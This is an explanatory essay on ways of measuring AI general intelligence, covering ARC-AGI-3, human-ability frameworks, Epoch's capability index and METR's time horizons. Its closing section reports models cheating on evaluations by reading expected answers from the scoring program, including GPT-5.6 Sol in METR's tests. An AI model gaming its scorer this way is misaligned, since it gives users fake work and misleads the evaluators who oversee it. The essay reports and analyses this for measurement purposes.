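Someone who knows the rules before the first move needs few actions but hasn't learned anything from the game. This would appear in the formula as a high P and a low GD, but in an action count it looks like high intelligence. Ning's results come from one small benchmark and can't show what was in Anthropic's training data, but they suggest that prior knowledge accounts for some of the gain.

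Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, gives a more direct example of skill that comes from prior experience. He had GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public games and gave them to a cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which then scored 96.42, above the 95.4 he lists as the human baseline. Gemini had learned from GPT-5.6's experience, which the action count left out. Agno, the software company that published the experiment, cautions that the private games are harder and unlike the public ones. Keeping games private makes this method much harder to use, but models can still draw on general knowledge about how puzzle games work.

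So an ARC-AGI-3 score measures how efficiently a system handles new games given everything it has already learned. This is useful, and an IQ test measures roughly the same thing in adults, who bring decades of experience to it. But the ARC-AGI-3 score is not the quantity Chollet defined, and nobody knows how to estimate the missing P for a large language model.

### Perception or reasoning?

People see an ARC grid as a picture with shapes in it, while a language model may receive it as a table of numbers, 4,096 of them for a full ARC-AGI-3 screen. Most people would do badly playing from the table. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* makes the objection in its subtitle: "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3".

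Chollet anticipated part of this. Dividing a scene into objects is one of the innate abilities that ARC assumes, and he expected systems without those abilities to be at a disadvantage. His position is consistent, but it means we can't tell from a low score whether a system reasons poorly or sees poorly. The Decoder's launch report cites Opus 4.6's 97.1% score on a known game as evidence that perception wasn't the obstacle. This isn't conclusive, because a harness made for one game can also specify what the model should look for.

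Astra's two scores are better evidence. According to ARC Prize, the harnesses differ in how they handle memory and reasoning, not in the input the model receives. Astra solved nearly everything with one harness, so poor perception can't be the main reason it scored 62.7% with the other. Perception may still have held back earlier models.

### Reading a near-perfect score

The 99.9% score could mean that machines now learn as efficiently as people, or that the games were too easy to capture what people can do. ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization. But it says, as it did when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a top score does not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the real world often has neither. ARC Prize is now considering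 tests of open-ended innovation.

Chollet warned about this problem before any machine did well on ARC, which counts against the charge of moving the goalposts. In 2019 he predicted that a system with human-level skill at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called the prediction highly speculative and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that building a chess champion would reveal how people think. He wrote that his prediction could fail in the same way if ARC had shortcuts that require no intelligence.

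ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence. Replacing each test once machines pass it makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't put the versions on a common scale. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, 90.4% and 30.2% on the three versions, and the scoring provides no way to convert points on one version into points on another.

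## The human-yardstick view: scoring machines against human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 scores machines by comparing their actions with those of human players, but only on one kind of game. Other researchers want to compare machines with people across the whole range of human mental abilities, arguing that people are the only example of general intelligence we know. If a machine with all of these abilities would be generally intelligent, we can score a lesser machine by how much of the range it covers.

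### From Turing's game to DeepMind's levels

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known comparison of this kind, the imitation game, in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) recounts that Turing used the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which was hard to define.

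Turing's imitation game is pass or fail, so it doesn't measure how intelligent a machine is. We could count how many judges a machine fools, but that would measure how closely it resembles a person. Being better than people at something is also a disadvantage in the game. Turing noticed that a machine would give itself away by doing arithmetic too quickly and accurately, so it would have to make mistakes on purpose.

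In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for grading the depth and breadth of a system's abilities separately. Depth runs from "Emerging" (roughly the level of an unskilled person) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults) to "Superhuman". Breadth is either narrow or general, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. According to Aguilera Briones, the researchers rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging AGI" and no public system as "Competent AGI".

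Percentiles give only a rank order, so they don't measure how much more capable an Expert system is than a Competent one. Assigning a level also requires decisions that the labels don't show. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) answers these questions in much more detail. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model behind many modern IQ tests. One of the paper's 33 authors is Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who combined Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's.

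They score ten domains, each worth 10 points, with tasks like those psychologists give to people:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
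| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
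| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Within each domain, the points go to narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other minds two each, and planning and adapting to feedback one each. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for induction and nothing for adapting. In long-term memory retrieval, both models lost all four points for accuracy because they often made up facts.

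This definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions in case a company has trained its model on them. This makes the definition harder to game than a fixed test, but it also allows two graders to arrive at different totals.

A score of 100% represents a person who has mastered all ten domains, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, so many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%. Because the scale stops at 100%, a machine gets no extra credit for doing mathematics better than any human.

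The totals hide large differences between abilities. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. Developers can partly make up for this by feeding earlier conversations back into the model or letting it look facts up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness, since feeding everything back becomes expensive and fails once a task has weeks of history. As in the dispute over ARC's harnesses, it makes sense to test the model without the workaround if we want to know which human abilities it has, and with the workaround if we want to know what a user can get done with it.

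The Center for AI Safety's website for the definition, *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two totals. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 57% doesn't indicate how the best models would score now.

### How much the total depends on the weights

Even with equal weights, a score depends on how the list of abilities divides up the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from McGrew's version of the model, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but uses only five domains, and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability because human thinking depends so much on having a body.

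We can recompute the totals from the published domain scores:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten domains equal | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics 20% each | 41% | 74% | 1.8 |
| The three memory domains 20% each | 24% | 44% | 1.8 |
| On-the-spot reasoning 50% | 15% | 63% | 4.2 |
| Half on sensorimotor ability | 13% | 39% | 3.1 |

(In the second to fourth rows, the other domains share the remaining weight equally. The last row averages reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and vision for the cognitive half, and assumes a score of zero for the other half.)

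None of these choices is absurd, yet GPT-5's total ranges from 39% to 74% depending on which is used. A reader who took the total as progress toward human-level intelligence could conclude that AI in 2025 had come less than half of the way or about three-quarters of it.

The order of the two models is much more robust. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in three, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The strict rule for ranking, which puts one model above another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, rarely gives an answer, but it does here. If each model had been ahead in some domains, the order would also have depended on the weights.

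The total also depends on the decision to add the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding lets a strength in one domain make up for a complete failure in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. GPT-5's score then falls from 58%, in the earlier version of the scores he used, to 16%. Replacing the zero with one in a hundred instead gives about 39%, so the result depends heavily on how small we assume an undetectable ability is.

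His preferred measure averages over a range of such rules, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the roughly 18% that the best version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities have no common unit, so the two numbers could be close by coincidence.

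His objection to adding up the scores is sound, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely share it. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

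### Rating questions by what they demand

A profile is more informative if its scores mean something outside the test that produced them. A score of 70% in reasoning depends on how hard the questions were, so we can't compare it with 70% in another test. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of questions from test-takers' answers, but new AI models arrive so often that the group of test-takers keeps changing.

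Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, take the difficulty from a written description instead. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), later appeared in *Nature*. Of its 18 scales, eleven are for general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because these can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability.

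Each scale starts at 0, for questions that don't require the ability, and has a top category for level 5 and above. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is what they learn in high school, and level 5 is what they learn in graduate school. In a classic test for children, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to predict where Sally will look. That question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

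The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had the language model GPT-4o rate every question on every scale. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's.

To find a model's level on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the share of correct answers at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and read off the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For Llama-3.1-405B on knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions remained, and the 50% point was 4.3.

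The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or the 4.3. Testing a new model doesn't change the 4.3 either, because only Llama's answers were used to calculate it.

The drawback of this independence is that the levels are only as good as the descriptions and the ratings. The curves can also assign a failure to the wrong ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a model at level 6 in formal sciences and level 1 in natural sciences that is given a question requiring level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. The model will probably fail because it lacks the natural science. But the question demands more formal science, so the failure lowers the model's formal science score and doesn't count toward its natural science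 score.

### Predicting success on new questions

We can also use the ratings to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The simplest way is to compare the model's level on each scale with the level the question requires. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect the model to fail because it falls short on the second scale.

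To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 language models. Each program took a question's 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly. They measured the accuracy of these predictions with the AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right receives a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

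| Questions to predict | From demand levels | From a fine-tuned language model | From word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

(These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.)

On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than a language model that the researchers had trained on the full text of the questions. But once the ratings exist, training with them takes about 4 seconds for each model tested, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. Their performance also dropped less on new tasks. On entirely new benchmarks, their AUROC fell to 0.75, and the other two methods lost much more.

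These results are good evidence that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard for machines. They are weaker evidence that each of the 18 scales measures a separate ability, because predictions can succeed even if several scales carry much the same information. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict nearly as well as the full set.

As one might expect, the profiles show that larger models know more and that models that reason step by step do better at logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, the step-by-step models also do better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions test this.

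*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* plots the profiles of 21 models by release date and finds that the best have passed level 5 on every scale. ADeLe has no questions rated above 5, so any higher score is extrapolated from how reliably a model answers easier questions and calls for caution. All the questions are in text, and the models had no tools.

### Calibrating the levels on everyone alive

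Level 3 in logic and level 3 in social understanding needn't be equally impressive, because people wrote the two descriptions separately. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to fix this by defining every level by how few people can reach it. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

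L = −log_B(p)

where B is a base they estimate for each scale. With a base of 10, half of humanity can answer a question at level 0.3, one person in ten can answer one at level 1, and one in 100,000 can answer one at level 5.

Comparisons between machines and "humans" usually use whichever people were easy to recruit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70%, so a model that scores 85% beats the average expert. Its lead over most people, who have no PhD in science, is far larger. Defining levels by the whole population makes the comparison group clear.

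Nobody has tested the whole world population, so Romero and colleagues start with published results from sources such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model a question, a description of the people who answered it and their success rate. They then prompt it to estimate the success rate for the world population, taking account of age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. To check the method, they used a subgroup's results to predict those of the full sample, and they report low errors for the best versions of their prompts.

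That check covers only people who took the tests, so it can't show how well the language model estimates the answers of people who didn't, such as a 60-year-old farmer. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls this extrapolation "too fragile for now" and uses only actual results from 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. Measured against those results, the best models between mid-2023 and mid-2024 overtook a student at about the top fifth of the class on every group of abilities where a comparison was possible.

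Even with perfect data, a level would measure rarity. Romero and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, which is formally right because changing the base multiplies every level by the same number and there is a true zero, where everyone succeeds. But level 4 is "twice" level 2 only in that one person in 10,000 succeeds instead of one in 100. The rarer person doesn't necessarily have twice the ability, just as the fastest runner in 10,000 isn't twice as fast as the fastest in 100.

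Another limit is that human results can calibrate the scale only up to the best human, so they can't be used to measure how far beyond that a machine has gone. With about eight billion people alive and a base of 10, a question that exactly one person can answer is at level 9.9, and a question that nobody can answer has no finite level.

### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists spent a century checking what their tests measure in people, but those checks don't necessarily apply to machines. The tests may lack measurement invariance. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards has a good working memory, but a language model may have the whole list in its input throughout, so the same task may not test its memory.

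*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three such tests for language models and found several differences of this kind. In one test, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes already searched. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their mistakes came largely from forgetting. The models always saw their earlier moves, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with pictures alone to 0.99 with text as well, although the text contained no new information. A low score would therefore suggest poor memory in a person, but not in GPT-5.

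Scores also depended on how the models had to answer. In text versions of Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of symbols, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by 56% to 54% when both chose from eight options. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 led by 61% to 39%. The researchers tested very few people, and their picture and text puzzles were different items, so exact comparisons with humans are unreliable. But the reversal between the two models doesn't depend on the human sample.

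One answer is to score only the abilities that make sense for both people and machines. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they considered them uninformative about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give these two abilities a fifth of the total weight. If they were dropped, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 63%, while GPT-4's would hardly change.

A second answer is that problems that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines too. Romero and colleagues cite earlier experiments with additions and anagrams, where the features that made a problem harder for people also made language models fail more often. ADeLe supports this, since its levels describe difficulty in human terms and still predict mach ​ines' failures. This seems a good reply to the claim that human scales are meaningless for machines. It doesn't show that every individual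 test works for them, because a correlation across thousands of questions can have exceptions, like the hidden tokens.

### Why human abilities?

Even if the tests worked perfectly, the list of abilities would come from one species. A list based on bats would presumably include echolocation. A machine might be very good at something no person can do, such as finding patterns in thousands of variables at once, and a list of human abilities would omit it.

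Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they set out to define human-level AI, so using human abilities as the standard isn't arbitrary. They deliberately separate human-level AI from other concepts, such as superintelligence or an AI that could replace human workers. This answers the objection to their definition, but it also limits what the score can tell us, because a machine could be far more capable than people in many ways and still score 90% because it can't process sound.

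Romero and colleagues defend the choice more generally. They argue that units usually rest on agreement, and note that people first based the metre on the size of the Earth. They also mention James Watt's horsepower, a unit based on horses that lets us compare a mill with a light bulb.

Horsepower works, however, because physicists can define power without mentioning horses, as work done per unit of time. The horse only sets the size of the unit. In the human-yardstick view, people supply both the unit and the list of what to measure, and there is no independent definition of intelligence to check whether the list is complete.

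## The performance-index view: one scale from many benchmarks, or from task length

Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues each defined intelligence before they scored anything. Most people who track AI progress don't start with a definition. They record how well systems do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and look for a single scale for all the results. Boring took a similar approach when he proposed that, until psychologists knew more, intelligence should be defined as what the tests measure.

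Benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. Its replacement has to be so hard that older systems all fail it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give examples of both problems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. No single benchmark can therefore show the whole rise from GPT-2 to o3. Researchers get around this by linking benchmarks through models that have taken several of them, or by rating every task by how long it takes a person.

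### Comparing models that took different tests

The research organisation Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*. Google DeepMind paid for the paper by Ho and colleagues that describes the method, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch.

The formula is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

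score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α corresponds to an item's discrimination. An example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
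| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its own level, and WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

To see how the linking works, take three invented models and two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
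| New model | not tested | 50% |

The old and new models have no benchmark in common. But we can rearrange the formula, as with Rasch's, to get a model's distance from a benchmark's difficulty:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

On the easy benchmark, the old model's 50% puts it at the benchmark's difficulty, and the middle model's 88% puts it 20 points above, so the middle model is 20 points ahead of the old one. On the hard benchmark, the new model is at the benchmark's difficulty, and the middle model's 12% puts it 20 points below. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the middle one and 40 ahead of the old one.

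The result also predicts the two missing scores. The new model should get about 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model about 2% on the hard one. Very different scores on these tests would be evidence against putting the three models on one scale.

The example assumed the slopes were known. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2, the same scores would put the new model only 10 points ahead of the middle one. Working out which slope is right requires at least two models that have been tested on both benchmarks. Suppose two such models are twice as far apart on the first benchmark as on the second, measured by the logarithm in the formula above. The gap in capability between them is the same on both benchmarks, so the first must have twice the slope. The method therefore works only if many models have been tested on many of the same benchmarks.

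### Two anchor models set the scale

If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores stay the same, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. They also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. We therefore can't determine from the data where the scale should start or how large a point should be.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For its public index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as a temperature scale can be set by the freezing and boiling points of water. In our example, if we set the middle model at 130 and the new one at 150, the old model gets 110; if we set them at 0 and 1, it gets −1.

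Epoch AI describes absolute ECI values as meaningless by themselves, but claims that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A good fit alone can't establish that. Ho and colleagues suggest using the jump between familiar models as a unit. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 on their scale, and o1-mini is about half that jump above GPT-4. They concede that this doesn't help much with future models, since few people could guess which tasks a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

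The two anchor models have no margin of error, because Epoch defines their values. The margin for any other model therefore measures the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

### Missing scores and near-perfect ones

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802, so about four-fifths of it was empty. A simple average would be misleading because a model not tested on the hard benchmarks would look better than one that was. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index avoids this problem by giving every model the same set of tests, but whenever its makers change the set, they have to retest the older models to keep the scores comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

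Epoch's method uses only the scores that exist. The paper's version finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which calculates how probable different values are given the scores. It reports the average for each model and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the method's assumptions are right. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

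A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a score of 99% puts a model about 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it about 33 points above. A few faulty questions could cause that change of less than one percentage point, which makes a difference of 11 ECI points. In the middle of the range, the same change in score makes a difference of about 0.2 points.

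Missing results are harmless if they are missing by accident, but companies may publish only the results that make their models look good. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. It can't prevent developers from training their models with particular benchmarks in mind. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

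The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that they use each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its weight, although the models would have answered the same questions. A very specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

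### How fast the index is rising

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has held the lead for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's September 2026 page on the model, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. The best score rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates that the trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

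Ho and colleagues found that progress had sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. They also tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The finding would be weak on its own, but data on task length show a similar change in the same year.

A newer estimate suggests that progress has accelerated further. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). This is compatible with the steady 16 points a year, because the higher estimate relies on models that Anthropic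 uses internally and has not released. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's measure is easier to interpret than the ECI, because no one can tell what GPT-5 can do from its score of 150. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

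METR first timed people with relevant expertise doing the tasks. It combined three sets of tasks, because no existing set ranged from tasks easy enough for GPT-2 to tasks hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest and hardest sets. The easiest has 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR uses human time to compare the difficulty of tasks, where Epoch's index uses overlapping models, so METR can add a new task without retesting every old model to find out how hard it is.

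METR then plots how often a model succeeds against the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. It fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂H − log₂t)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at 16-minute tasks, 5 of 10 at 64-minute tasks and 2 of 10 at 256-minute tasks. A curve with β = 0.69 goes through all three points. At this steepness, the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

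| Human time | 16 min | 32 min | 64 min | 128 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The model's 50% time horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes. If the same curve holds for very short tasks, the model is 99% reliable only on those that take a person less than 39 seconds. So we can't count on the model to finish a task that takes a person an hour, even though its 50% time horizon is about that long.

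The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead. Suppose a second model has a 50% time horizon of 50 minutes but a curve twice as steep. Its 80% time horizon is then 25 minutes, so it trails the first model at 50% but leads it at 80%.

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time people take is a good predictor of models' success on its tasks. It suggests that models struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. But the assumption fails for some tasks, such as copying out a phone book, which takes a person days and a computer less than a second. Zhou and colleagues gave task length its own scale in ADeLe for a related reason.

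### From thirty seconds to twelve hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these 50% time horizons from METR's chart:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

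Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR's estimates depend on the period and the set of tasks. It first found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of about four months since 2024. In January 2026, it used a revised set of tasks and calculated 89 days for the period since 2024, but in March it corrected its model of the data, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. A one-year forecast would have time horizons growing to about 3 times their current length with a doubling time of seven months, 8 times with four months, and 17 times with 89 days.

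Ho and colleagues compared the time horizons with their own capability scores. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that appear in both data sets, and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that the time horizon doubles with roughly every 5 points. At 15 points a year, that means three doublings a year, or one every four months, so the two measures broadly agree on the speed of progress.

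### Too few long tasks

METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy," Lee reports.

The curve from the example shows how this happens. Suppose a model solves all the short tasks, and its estimate depends on one attempt at each of five 16-hour tasks. Two successes give odds of 2 to 3, which puts the 50% time horizon at about 11 hours. Three successes put it at 24 hours, and four put it at 64. With five successes, the data put no upper limit on the horizon.

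Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has more often had to guess the human time for long tasks instead of measuring it, which adds another source of error. She doesn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour result literally, but still regards it as a reason to expect faster progress. In January she had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks.

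Witkin is much harsher in *Against the METR graph*, objecting that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, largely its own peers. How serious this is depends on whether we use the chart for the time horizons themselves or for how fast they grow. If everyone in the group took twice as long as a typical expert would, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be right. If the group was slow only on the long tasks, or METR guessed too high only for those, the growth would look faster than it was. The guessed times therefore threaten the trend more than a group that was slow at everything.

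Witkin also thinks the tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. METR had itself listed many of the ways they differ from real work. A computer can score all the tasks automatically, none involve working with or against others, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin's conclusion that we learn almost nothing of substance from the chart seems too strong, since it measures progress on self-contained software tasks and METR claimed little more for it.

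### When a model cheats

A model can also complete a task in a way that its designers did not intend, for example by finding the expected answer in the scoring program. METR then has to decide what to count as success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at four-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cases of cheating. Using the same curve again:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
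|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | 2.7 hours |
| Leave it out | 57% | 5.3 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | 9.3 hours |

One reason to count cheating as failure is that a user who wanted honest work didn't get it. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting it as failure could understate what the model can do. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the scorer. METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when it got three incompatible figures depending on how it scored cheating. It did not consider them robust.

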